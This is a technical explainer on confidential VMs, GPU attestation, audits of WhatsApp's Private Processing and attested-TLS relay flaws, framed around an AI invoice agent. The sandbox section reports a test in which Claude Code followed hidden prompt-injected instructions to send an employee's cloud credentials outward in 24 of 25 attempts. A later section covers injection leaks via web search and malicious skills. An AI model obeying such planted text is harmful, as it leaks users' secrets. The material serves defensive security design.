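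The policy sets the minimum firmware interface version, whether the virtual machine may migrate to another server, and whether the hypervisor may debug it. Debugging includes a command that decrypts the virtual machine's memory. If the policy allows debugging, the hypervisor can read the token even when the attestation report has a genuine signature and the right digest. The broker therefore has to check the policy in the report as well as the digest, and refuse any machine whose policy allows debugging.

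### Reading the report

To get a report, the virtual machine sends the security processor 64 bytes of its own choice. The firmware puts them in a 1,184-byte report and signs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attestation as the work of a TPM, but SEV-SNP's basic report does not involve one. These are the fields that matter most to the broker:

| Field | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 8 bytes | The rules from the launch, including whether debugging is allowed |
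| Report data | 64 bytes | Whatever the virtual machine supplied |
| Measurement | 48 bytes | The launch digest |
| Host data | 32 bytes | A value that the hypervisor supplied at launch |
| Identity key digest | 48 bytes | A hash of the key that signed the company's expected digest |
| Firmware versions | Four fields of 8 bytes | Security versions of the firmware and microcode, such as those now installed and those at launch |
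| Chip identifier | 64 bytes | Which processor this is, unless the operator has masked it |

The virtual machine supplies the 64 bytes of report data, and the firmware does not interpret them. The virtual machine could use a 64-byte SHA-512 hash of the broker's nonce and a public key it has just created. The signed report then shows that the request is fresh and that the key belongs to the measured machine, so the broker can encrypt its reply to that key. The hypervisor can also request a report on the virtual machine, but the firmware then fills the field with zeros, so the hypervisor cannot get a report that ties its own key to the company's machine.

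The security processor derives the signing key from a chip-unique secret and the security versions of its firmware and microcode, so the chip gets a new key when AMD fixes a flaw and raises a version number. The old, flawed firmware cannot derive this key, so it cannot pass as the new version. Newer firmware can derive the older keys, and an operator may use an old one for a while after an update to give customers time to fetch the new certificates. The broker should therefore set a minimum version and reject reports below it.

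The certificate chain behind the signature starts with AMD's root key. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, AMD runs a public service that supplies the last certificate in the chain for a given chip and version.

A cloud provider can instead load a key that AMD derives from a secret kept for that provider. This key identifies the provider rather than the chip, which may be more useful for the mailbox because an attacker who buys an AMD server cannot present it as one of the provider's machines. Signatures from both kinds of key use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method that is not one of NIST's post-quantum standards.

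Intel TDX reports also contain a launch measurement and a 64-byte field, plus four registers that the virtual machine can extend as it boots, much like a TPM's PCRs. SEV-SNP has no such registers, but it can divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels. A vTPM can run at the highest level, where malware in the machine's main operating system cannot reach it.

### Adding a GPU

If the company runs the agent's language model on its own rented machine, the text of its invoices will also go to a GPU, a separate device with its own memory. NVIDIA first offered a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, according to Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The best-known Hopper model is the H100. Accounts by Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, and NVIDIA describe how the GPU joins a confidential VM:

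1. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100 during production and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it checks and measures its firmware.
3. The GPU's driver, running in the confidential VM, opens a session using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. The GPU signs its measurements together with its half of a key exchange.
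4. The driver checks the signature and the measurements, either by itself or through NVIDIA's online service. The driver and the GPU then compute a shared encryption key.

The GPU has to sign its measurements and its half of the key exchange together. If it signed only the measurements, a hostile host could forward them with its own half of the key exchange, and the driver would share a key with the host instead of the GPU.

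After this exchange, only ciphertext travels between the processor and the GPU. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, the hypervisor can still reset the GPU but cannot reach sensitive data on it, and a hardware firewall blocks other GPUs from reading its memory.

A valid report from the GPU gives little assurance without one from the main processor. The GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but the driver holds the other copy of the session key. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor could copy that key, or read the invoices before the driver encrypts them. *Mind the Trust Gap*, a Stanford post by Biderman, Narayan and Ré on private chat with cloud models, notes that the program on the main processor also handles the unencrypted text and the model's weights. The broker therefore needs the confidential VM's report first, with a measurement that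 covers the driver and the code that checks the GPU.

Their own demonstration shows how the processor side can limit what the whole system guarantees. It ran on a confidential H100 in Azure, where the virtual machine included closed-source Microsoft code. They concede that the demo therefore required trust in Azure, the party it was meant to exclude.

The broker must also check that the two reports describe connected devices, since an attacker might combine a good processor report with one from a GPU in another machine. *OpenPcc* handles this with a composite token that covers the processor and the GPU, together with the machine's public key.

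In principle, a GPU could protect data without the confidential VM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the main processor passes along ciphertext that only the accelerator can decrypt. That could work for a service that only runs a model, but an agent host gains less because the agent's program, tools and credentials are all on the main processor.

### Direct connections, several GPUs and whole racks

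In the first confidential GPU systems, the processor blocked the GPU from the virtual machine's private memory. The driver had to encrypt the data in software and copy it to a shared memory area called a bounce buffer, where the GPU could read it. Newer processors let the virtual machine authenticate a device and then give it direct access to private memory over a hardware-encrypted link. AMD calls this Trusted I/O, and Intel calls it TDX Connect. An Intel white paper describes bounce buffers as a temporary measure until TDX Connect is available.

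The processor, the GPU and the software all have to support the direct link. AMD lists Trusted I/O as a feature of its processors from the EPYC 9005 series on. NVIDIA's 580 series drivers made confidential mode generally available on the newer B200 GPU, but their release notes still specify a bounce buffer and only one GPU per confidential VM.

A large model needs several GPUs, and the connections between them also carry secrets. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* includes a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with several linked Hopper GPUs. The switches between the GPUs become part of the trusted computing base, so a verifier also needs evidence about them. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for the company's latest GPU switch and several of its network cards.

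NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the boundary to a rack of 72 GPUs. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* describes it as a rack-scale TEE that encrypts the high-speed links between its processors. The article also reports that eleven cloud companies, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Nebius, are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

### What is shipping in late 2026

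Confidential VMs are an established product. AMD began shipping processors with SEV-SNP in early 2021, and *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* lists Azure, AWS and Google Cloud among its users. Newer processors can also support more confidential VMs. Each VM needs its own key, and AMD says the first EPYC generation could hold 15 keys, compared with 1,006 in the 9004 series. AMD's list now includes the 9006 series, which has defences against physical and side-channel attacks. Its post-quantum support is limited to LMS, a type of signature used mainly for firmware.

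Customers can get the confidential mode on single Hopper and B200 GPUs. According to the Intel paper, Google Cloud already offers TDX machines that can work with NVIDIA GPUs.

TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, a Chinese news report of 18 November 2026, says that NVIDIA has begun shipping Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and that they are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Azure, Oracle and Nebius. It does not mention confidential mode, so it does not show that customers can already rent a rack with that protection switched on. A customer would have to ask for an attestation report to find out.

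### A sandbox protects the host from the agent

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. A sandbox protects the machine and its owner from the agent, while a confidential VM protects the agent from the machine's operator. The two are easy to confuse because a sandbox may also be a virtual machine.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes how Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop computer. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store and never enter the virtual machine, in case the agent misbehaves. The invoice agent's broker instead sends the token into the virtual machine and keeps it from the host.

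Confidential VMs and limits on an agent's file access and outgoing traffic protect against different threats, so neither can replace the other. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, a programming agent, a prompt with hidden instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A confidential VM would not have helped, because the agent itself read the file and opened the connection. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic work here. Those limits would not stop a cloud operator from reading the credentials from memory, which a confidential VM is designed to prevent.

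The company can combine the two by running a sandbox inside a confidential VM. A small program outside the sandbox would hold the token and fetch the mail, so that neither the cloud provider nor the agent could read the token. In both cases, isolation also prevents security software on the host from monitoring what happens inside. Anthropic's business customers raised this problem with Claude Cowork, and Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, though these don't provide live monitoring.

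### Computing on data without exposing it

With homomorphic encryption, a server computes on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result, which only the data's owner can decrypt. With secure multiparty computation, several servers each hold a share of the data that reveals nothing by itself, and they exchange messages to compute the result. Secrecy depends on mathematics or on the servers not colluding, rather than on a chip maker's isolation.

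For language models, these methods are still very slow or need special preparation. *OpenPcc* cites THOR, which runs a model on a GPU under homomorphic encryption and produces about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 42 minutes. SPRINT, which uses multiparty computation, requires developers to retrain the model first.

Homomorphic encryption would also prevent the invoice agent from logging in to the mail server from the cloud machine. The server requires the actual token, but the cloud machine would hold only an encrypted version that it cannot decrypt. Another machine would have to decrypt the token and log in, and the company would need to protect that machine instead. In a confidential VM, the agent can use the token directly.

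## What a measurement covers and who can check it

The argument for releasing the token depends partly on the measurement covering everything that affects what runs, and on the verifier knowing which measurements are good. If either condition is false, the key broker can receive the measurement it expected and still send the token to a program that leaks it.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Some of the best public evidence on both premises comes from an audit of Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's optional AI features. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. But a server must have the text of a user's unread messages to summarise them. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026), the messages go to confidential VMs with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, which are meant to prevent anyone,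 including Meta, from accessing them there.

The WhatsApp app on the user's phone acts as the broker, checking the attestation report and sending the messages only if it passes. The attacker to worry about is Meta, or one of its engineers, since Meta runs the servers and writes the software inside the confidential VMs.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. Six consultants worked a total of 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025, before the launch, with access to the source code and the deployed machines. They assumed an attacker inside Meta who could physically reach the servers. They found 28 issues and rated eight high severity.

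### Getting past a correct measurement

Meta's confidential VM read some environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts, from a host-supplied disk image that the launch measurement did not cover. On Linux, the LD_PRELOAD variable makes the system load a chosen library into a program before the program's own code runs. An engineer with access to the host could have put a malicious library on the disk image, disguised as one of the expected files, and set LD_PRELOAD to load it. The library would have run with administrator rights inside the VM and could have copied out messages, and phones would still have accepted the attestation report. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters drawn from letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

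ACPI tables describe a computer's hardware to its operating system, and in a virtual machine the hypervisor supplies them. They can contain small programs that the operating system runs when it sets up devices. Hess and colleagues wrote a table for an imaginary device whose setup program stored a chosen value at a chosen memory address, and they found the value there after the VM booted. A hostile hypervisor could use this method to read or change protected memory. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the VM's own operating system carries out the access. The launch digest did not cover the tables, so the added table did not change it. Meta switched to a bootloader that compares the tables with an expected hash, and the launch digest now covers that hash.

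The third case concerns the processor's firmware version, which phones need to know so that they can refuse firmware with known flaws. The firmware itself writes the version number into the attestation report, so an attacker who controls old firmware can enter the latest number. However, the attacker still has to sign the report with the old version's key, and AMD's certificate for that key shows which version it belongs to. WhatsApp's app used to rely on the number in the report without checking it against the certificate, but it now checks.

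Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concludes from such cases that developers must either measure each piece of data that a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta's fixes fit this rule, since it added the ACPI tables to the measurement and had the measured software check the environment variables, which it left unmeasured.

Other high-severity findings involved missing checks. Meta's software switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never verified the GPU's own attestation report, so an engineer could have inserted a device that imitated a protected GPU. Phones also accepted old attestation reports as fresh ones.

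### What Meta fixed

Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It did not fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons for each. Trail of Bits writes that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but in the detailed results from Hess and colleagues, two of the four partly fixed issues are high severity.

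First, phones accepted any genuine AMD processor, including those whose signing keys anyone can download from the internet. Meta now publishes a hash of the certificate of each processor it uses, which lets outsiders look for known stolen keys but not check that the processors are intact. Second, outsiders cannot rebuild the VM images from source code.

Meta commissioned a second audit, a 115-person-day review described in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 vulnerabilities from this audit, which brings the total across the two audits to 49, though some may be duplicates. Trail of Bits expects other TEE deployments to repeat the same subtle flaws, but a company that rents one machine for an invoice agent is unlikely to pay for a similar audit.

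### Thousands of good values

Even if the measurement covers everything, the verifier still has to know which values are good. Ryan Hurst, who has worked on firmware transparency at Google, argues in *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* (Unmitigated Risk, April 2026) that no public database of known-good TPM measurements has ever existed, although TPMs have been standard for twenty years.

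One reason is the number of combinations. Suppose that a fleet of servers uses 20 firmware versions, 5 bootloaders, 30 kernels and 4 configurations, and that any of them can occur together. The number of acceptable states is

20 × 5 × 30 × 4 = 12,000

One more kernel adds another 400 combinations (20 × 5 × 4). Hurst gives a smaller example, with 72 combinations for one hardware model and 360 for five. Even identical software can produce different values, because a machine may start its drivers in a different order on each boot.

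A single fixed image avoids the problem because an AWS Nitro Enclave or an SGX enclave has one measurement for each release. A company that accepts the current and previous releases needs a list of two values. This is a good reason to build the invoice agent as one sealed image and replace it at each update, instead of installing updates on a running machine.

### Judging the boot log entry by entry

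Where a fixed image isn't practical, the verifier can judge each entry in the event log separately and use the TPM's final value only to check the log, as Garrett proposed in a 2016 post on the blog mjg59. In the example above, the verifier would need 20 + 5 + 30 + 4 = 59 approved values instead of 12,000, and a new kernel would add one. The order of the entries would no longer matter. If the log contains the full text of a measured command, the verifier can also match that text against a pattern and accept harmless variations without listing them all.

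According to Hurst, the attestation services of Intel, Google Cloud and Azure check properties of the event log instead of matching final values. But log entries are often hard to interpret. A firmware entry may give only a memory address and a size, and some manufacturers use undocumented formats. An entry's description may also be false, because the TPM's hash generally does not cover it.

Sometimes the log itself is wrong. *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* (Garrett, writing as mjg59, 2023) describes a machine whose firmware miscalculated a log entry about its secure boot policy. The log therefore did not reproduce the TPM's value, and the verifier could not tell whether secure boot was on. Garrett and a coworker connected a logic analyser to the circuit board, recorded what the processor sent to the TPM, and found the correct value. They had to write the correction into their software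 by hand because they could find no public documentation for the measurement. Few companies would do all this work for every server model they rent.

Another option is a signed baseline, in which the company's security team signs the values it considers acceptable and the verifier accepts any value with such a signature. This makes updates easier because the verifier's settings don't have to change. The risk moves to the signing key, since anyone who steals it can approve a malicious boot.

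### Reference values from the manufacturer

Most organisations get their reference values by starting a machine they believe to be clean and recording what it measures. If the machine already contains malicious firmware, the organisation will approve it. Reference values from the manufacturer would avoid this problem and spare thousands of organisations from repeating the same work.

Standards exist for publishing reference values. CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), a compact, machine-readable format from the IETF, had reached its ninth draft by December 2025. RFC 9683, a finished IETF document about checking network devices with TPMs, requires software suppliers to provide signed reference values. But the requirement applies only to those who choose to follow the document, and Hurst reports that most manufacturers do not publish their values.

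NVIDIA is an exception because it runs a service that provides the expected measurements of its GPU firmware and drivers. Meta's Private Processing uses this service and further restricts some components to the versions Meta has deployed. This helps because a manufacturer's reference value shows only that the manufacturer released the software, and an old release with a serious flaw also has a genuine reference value.

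### Rebuilding the software from source

The company can calculate the reference value for the agent's own code itself. Customers and others who rely on the agent have to trust the company about what the hash represents unless they can rebuild the program. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash.

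In Private Processing, Hess and colleagues found that somebody had compiled the VM's boot firmware by hand and that the build system fetched the finished file from internal storage. They describe how one engineer could exploit this. The firmware is supposed to compare all 32 bytes of a hash before it accepts the kernel and the initial file system, but the engineer replaces it with a version that compares only the first four. This version works normally in tests, so the company approves its measurement. The engineer then varies a malicious file system until its hash begins with the right four bytes, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts (2³²) on average. A computer can do that, but it could not feasibly match all 32 bytes.

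Meta has since put its binaries under version control, as source code or recorded hashes, so a single engineer can no longer make such a swap unnoticed. But as of the last fix review, in May 2025, outsiders still could not fully reproduce the images. *OpenPcc* notes that outsiders can inspect the software images of Apple's private AI service but cannot rebuild them either, because Apple has published only part of the source code and build process.

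A reproducible build shows that a program came from particular source code. Someone still has to read that code and find it acceptable.

### Public logs of released builds

A transparency log is a public list that an operator can add entries to but should not be able to delete entries from. If phones connect only to servers whose measurements are in the log, the operator can still run malicious software on those servers, but doing so leaves permanent evidence in the log.

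Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the server system behind its Apple Intelligence features, works this way. According to another post by Hurst on Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to a log, users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match an entry, and researchers can test the software in a virtual environment that Apple provides. These checks depend on accurate measurements, but Apple also makes the hardware that produces them, and a chip could be made to report the hash of a published build while running another.

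WhatsApp uses a log signed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Hess and colleagues found several ways around it:

- Phones did not check which log an entry came from, so an engineer could have registered a malicious build in a test log that nobody monitored.
- Old entries never expired, so Meta could have gone back to a build with a known flaw.
- When a model file failed its log check, the system printed an error and started anyway.

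Meta fixed all three, and VM images now expire after three weeks. It did not link the log's entries to each other, so Cloudflare could show different histories to different researchers. The auditors suggested including the previous entry's hash in each new entry, much as a TPM extends a register. In October 2026 Meta still described a simple log kept by a third party.

A log is also useful only if people can examine what it lists. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised that independent researchers could continuously verify the system. Under the current rules, Meta releases program files to "eligible researchers" and may hold back builds that contain undisclosed security fixes, typically for up to 90 days. Since an image expires after a few weeks, Meta could deploy and retire one before any outsider has seen it. Researchers could still discover a malicious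 build later, but only after it had exposed users' messages.

### When the cloud provider checks its own machines

The company in the mailbox example might not want to maintain a verifier. Azure and Google Cloud both offer attestation services, but a provider that runs the machine and also checks its evidence could approve an unprotected machine. The broker would then receive a correctly signed result and release the token. Hurst points to Intel Trust Authority, a verification service independent of the cloud provider, as a way to avoid this problem. For a machine with Intel's TDX, using the service requires little additional trust, because the customer already depends on Intel for the processor and its signing keys.

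An independent verifier still needs reference values. If the cloud provider supplies the VM's firmware and is the only source for its correct hash, the verifier can confirm that the provider supplied the firmware, but not that it is harmless. The company also has to set a sensible policy. The sample client in *OpenPcc* uses Intel Trust Authority and accepts processors with an "out of date" status. That is convenient for a prototype, but a broker with the same policy would release the token to a machine with known, unpatched flaws.

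The relying party can also do the checking itself, as WhatsApp's app does using its built-in AMD root key and minimum firmware versions. This removes the outside service, but Meta writes the app, and most users would not notice a version that skipped the checks. The guarantee therefore also depends on researchers who examine the app and on the app stores that distribute it. The audit by Hess and colleagues did not cover the app stores. The company with the invoice agent is less exposed to this problem because it can write its own broker and doesn't have to trust another company to include the checks.

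### Prompts, tools, skills and memory

These methods work best for software that changes rarely. An agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, tool list, memory and installed skills (packages of instructions and sometimes code for particular tasks), any of which may change daily. If the company measured them all as one image, the broker would refuse the token after every change until someone approved a new hash. If it measured none of them, an attacker might only need to add a sentence to the prompt, rather than use a malicious library as in the WhatsApp case.

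The company therefore has to decide for each input whether to measure it, have measured code validate it, or treat it as hostile. This is one workable division for the invoice agent:

| Input | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | Measure | It affects every action, and the company can approve each new version |
| Tool list | Validate | Measured code can hold the permitted tools and addresses, so that a setting can turn a tool off but not add one |
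| Installed skills | Measure each one | A skill may contain code, so the agent should load only packages the company has approved |
| Memory | Validate where it came from, treat the content as hostile | It changes with every invoice, and the agent's notes may repeat an attacker's words |
| Invoices and search results | Treat as hostile | Strangers write them |

Meta publishes hashes of its prompts and models but keeps their contents private, so outsiders can see that a prompt has changed but not how. Hess and colleagues found that the hash covered the files' contents but not their names. An engineer could therefore rename the files so that the system used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations, without changing the hash. Meta left this unfixed, partly on the grounds that the files contain no code. That defence is weaker for an agent with access to a mailbox, because its prompt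 can cause harm without containing code.

Skills bring back the problem of combinations, because twelve optional skills can be on or off in 4,096 ways (2¹²). Approving 12 separate hashes is easier but can miss dangerous pairs. For example, a skill that reads mail and a skill that posts to websites may each be harmless alone, but together they give an attacker a way to steal the mail.

When an agent loads a skill also matters. Meta loads its application packages only when the VM boots and must restart it to change them, so a package can't change after it is measured. An agent that installs skills while running lacks this protection.

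The measuring software can also be attacked. In a VM like Meta's, the processor measures the base system, and a program inside the VM measures whatever loads later. Hess and colleagues warn that an application that breaks out of its container could make that program report false measurements. A malicious skill could do the same and remove itself from the record. Storing measurements in registers that software can extend but not reset would at least preserve the entry made before the skill ran. Intel TDX has such registers, as does a vTPM that the main operating system cannot alter.

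The remaining defence against hostile inputs is to limit what the agent can do after reading them. Meta states in its Private Processing white paper that prompt injection exposes nothing to outsiders because the system's features share no data with anyone else. But the paper also describes an optional web search that sends unencrypted queries to Meta's ordinary servers and on to search companies. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, partly because of prompt injection. Those limits still let out up to 500 characters per prompt, enough for a password or a typical access token.

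## Tying the proof to a connection and a key

Suppose the company's virtual machine has a genuine AMD processor and runs the approved agent. An impostor contacts the key broker, pretends to be that machine and asks for the mailbox token. The broker sends a nonce, which the impostor forwards to the real machine. The real machine returns a signed report containing the nonce, and the impostor forwards it to the broker. The broker finds a valid signature, the right measurement and a fresh nonce, so it sends the token over the connection that delivered the report, which ends at the impostor's computer.

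Everything in the report is true, but it doesn't show who is at the other end of the connection. The signature shows only which chip produced the report, and the nonce shows only that the chip produced it after the broker asked. The broker therefore needs separate evidence for the fourth premise, that the connection ends inside the measured machine.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reads each request meant for a confidential service and then passes it on to the real service. The user still gets the expected answer and may not notice anything.

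### Putting a key in the report

The usual remedy is to bind the program's public key to the report. The measured program puts a hash of the nonce and its own new public key in the report, for example in SEV-SNP's 64-byte report data field. The broker computes the same hash from the nonce it sent and the public key it received. If the impostor has substituted a different key, the hashes don't match and the broker refuses to send the token. If the impostor forwards the genuine key, the broker encrypts the token to that key, and the impostor cannot decrypt it.

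This works only if nobody else has the private key, and the report provides no evidence of that. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that the firmware signs the 64 bytes without any information about how the program made its key. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. Someone might be able to guess a key made from such numbers, though Sardar and colleagues know of no attested connection that failed this way.

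A binding can also be incomplete. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes a flaw in Constellation, Edgeless Systems' software for confidential clusters. Constellation tied the connection's key to a machine's TPM but not to the boot measurements in its PCRs, so an insider at the cloud provider could have added their own machine to a customer's cluster.

According to Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*, Keylime's verifier used a fixed nonce instead of a fresh one for each challenge, which let an intruder with administrator rights stockpile valid quotes and reuse them.

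### How a TLS connection gets its keys

A key in the report is enough to deliver a single secret. A longer exchange, such as a chat, normally runs over TLS, and the client needs to verify that the TLS connection ends in the measured machine.

In TLS 1.3, each side picks a secret number for the connection and sends the other a public number computed from it. In a toy version, the public number is the remainder when 5^secret is divided by 23. The client picks 6 and sends 8, and the server picks 15 and sends 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again. An impostor between them picks 13 and sends 21 to both.

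| Connection | First party computes | Second party computes | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client and server, directly | 19^6 → 2 | 8^15 → 2 | **2** |
| Client and impostor | 21^6 → 18 | 8^13 → 18 | **18** |
| Impostor and server | 19^13 → 7 | 21^15 → 7 | **7** |

The impostor has two connections with different secrets. If the server's report contains a value derived from 7, a client whose secret is 18 will reject it. Real connections use far larger numbers and check them, so an impostor has no practical way to make the secrets match.

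The server then sends its certificate, signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key and ends its part of the handshake with a "Finished" message. Both sides use the shared secret and all the messages up to that point to derive the application traffic keys, which encrypt the actual data.

### Attestation during the handshake or after it

Attested TLS combines a TLS connection with attestation of the machine at the other end. The server can send its attestation report with its certificate during the handshake, so the client can check both before the connection opens. But the report cannot contain anything derived from the application traffic keys, which will protect the client's data, because those keys depend on the Finished message, which is sent after the report.

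After the handshake, it can. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose a method based on the TLS exporter, a standard function that lets both ends compute the same value from the connection's secrets without sending it:

exported value = TLS-Exporter("EXPORTER-cmw-attestation", context, 32)

binding value = Hash(public key || exported value)

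The context identifies the request and can contain the verifier's nonce, and 32 is the length in bytes. The machine puts the binding value in its report, and the client computes the value from its own end of the connection. If an impostor sits between them, the client and the machine have different secrets, so their values differ.

The draft adds several conditions:

- The machine must generate its private key inside the TEE and never let it out.
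- The measurement must cover the TLS software.
- Neither side may send application data until attestation succeeds.
- The client may not resume an old session, because a resumed connection has a different exported value.

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) compares the options. SC Media UK explains that in a diversion, an attacker silently redirects the connection to a compromised machine. In a relay, the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one.

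| When the machine makes its report | What the report can contain | Attacks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | A key that already exists | Replay of an old report, diversion |
| During the handshake | Nonces, the server's public key, values from the first messages | Diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | A value derived from the finished connection's secrets | None |

The empty entry for attestation after the handshake does not prove that the method is secure. In *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar (2026), one of the method's designers, states only a belief that it can achieve the strongest binding.

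### WhatsApp's fix and the seven mechanisms

Before the first audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing, its attestation reports contained no fresh data from the phone. Trail of Bits explains that an attacker who broke into a confidential VM once could have saved its report and TLS keys, then run a fake server anywhere and shown every phone the same report. Stolen TLS session keys normally expose only that session, but this attacker could have kept impersonating the server indefinitely.

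Meta fixed this by adding the client's TLS nonce, a random number that the phone sends in its first handshake message, to the report, so a saved report fails on the next connection. The auditors also recommended a stronger design for such systems, in which the report contains a value derived from the handshake's messages, as in the exporter proposal.

The difference between the two turned out to matter. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of binding a report during the handshake. They found relay attacks against all seven, including the client's TLS nonce. ESORICS 2026, a computer security conference, accepted their paper. Sardar summarises the results by asking which of the connection's secrets each method ties the report to:

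| What the report contains | Shared secret | Handshake traffic key | Application traffic key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or the last two together | No | No | No |
| A value exported early in the handshake, alone or with the attestation nonce, or with that nonce and the public key | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' improved method | Yes | Yes | No |

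The access an attacker needs depends on what the report contains. If it contains only a nonce, the attacker doesn't have to steal a key, because a genuine machine will sign a report for any nonce it receives. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the private key. Sardar and colleagues say an attacker could get the private key if someone outside the agent supplies it at run time or a bug in the code leaks it.

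CVE-2026-33697, the public record of the flaw, concerns the second case. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, from the US vulnerability database, lists one affected product, the confidential computing system Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. According to VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos*, Cocos AI tied its report to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection, so an attacker needed only that key. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and its attack complexity high. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* reports that no patch was available when the record was published in March.

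The researchers say the finding also applies to Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a demonstration project of the Confidential Computing Consortium. The consortium's project closed in July. In September, another affected company, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable, but they now listed Meta's updated specification as using a nonce and the server's public key together. Under the conditions they describe, an attacker would then also need the private key, which makes the attack much harder.

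A key extracted from a confidential VM can be more valuable than the messages on that machine, which the thief may also be able to read. Gu and colleagues show that if a service identifies itself and binds its reports with the same long-lived key, a thief can impersonate it on ordinary hardware. Their system, TLSLatch, instead attests that the server's public number for the current connection came from the confidential VM. It holds back the client's data until that check succeeds, so a stolen certificate key is not enough to impersonate the service.

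Sardar and colleagues also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the CVE has a higher severity score than known hardware attacks. That comparison is weak because two of the hardware attacks they list have no CVE and therefore no score. Their list of 14 published advisories also overstates the number of separate flaws. Three entries describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, and another concerns container images that Contrast's policies failed to check.

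The formal model also covers only servers that attest themselves to clients. The invoice agent's virtual machine would normally be a client, because it contacts the broker, and the researchers make no claims about clients that attest themselves to servers. The virtual machine's attestation still needs a binding, as the opening example shows.

### A flaw in the protocol

Van Lare (2026), an executive at the confidential-computing vendor Anjuna, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that news coverage exaggerated the finding. Van Lare accepts the flaw but places it in the protocol. The processors still isolate memory and sign genuine reports, and the research assumes that they do. This is a fair reading of the analysis, but the flaw can still send a user's messages to the wrong machine.

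Van Lare recommends attesting each machine first, giving it a secret if it passes, and then using that secret to set up the connection. This approach, which Anjuna sells, avoids the timing problem, but whoever releases the secret must still encrypt it to a key in the attestation report. Otherwise an impostor can forward a genuine report and collect the secret, as in the opening example.

The IETF has a working group on this problem, SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport). Its charter forbids changes to TLS's existing messages or the way it derives keys, and calls for formal analysis alongside the specification. In autumn 2026, the group's IETF page listed one adopted document, on security goals and use cases.

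The protocols for attesting during and after the handshake are both still proposals by individuals, and they share four authors. An older design for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn by its authors in July. A newer one, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), is still under discussion. Sardar calls its August version vulnerable, and its authors published another in September. The proposal for attestation after the handshake was on the agenda for the IETF's 127th meeting when its latest version appeared on 2 November. A company that needs attested TLS today has no finished standard to follow.

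### Releasing the mailbox token

The broker can avoid much of this difficulty because it has only one short secret to deliver. With a token that lasts an hour, an arbitrary choice for this example, the release could work as follows:

1. **Request.** The virtual machine creates a new key pair in its protected memory, sends the broker the public key and asks for the mailbox token. The broker replies with a nonce.
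2. **Evidence.** The virtual machine hashes the nonce, the public key and the name of the requested secret. It puts the hash in the report data, and the processor signs the report.
3. **Policy check.** The broker recomputes the hash and has the verifier check the signature, measurement, firmware version and debugging setting. It also checks that the machine belongs to the company and that this agent may have this token.
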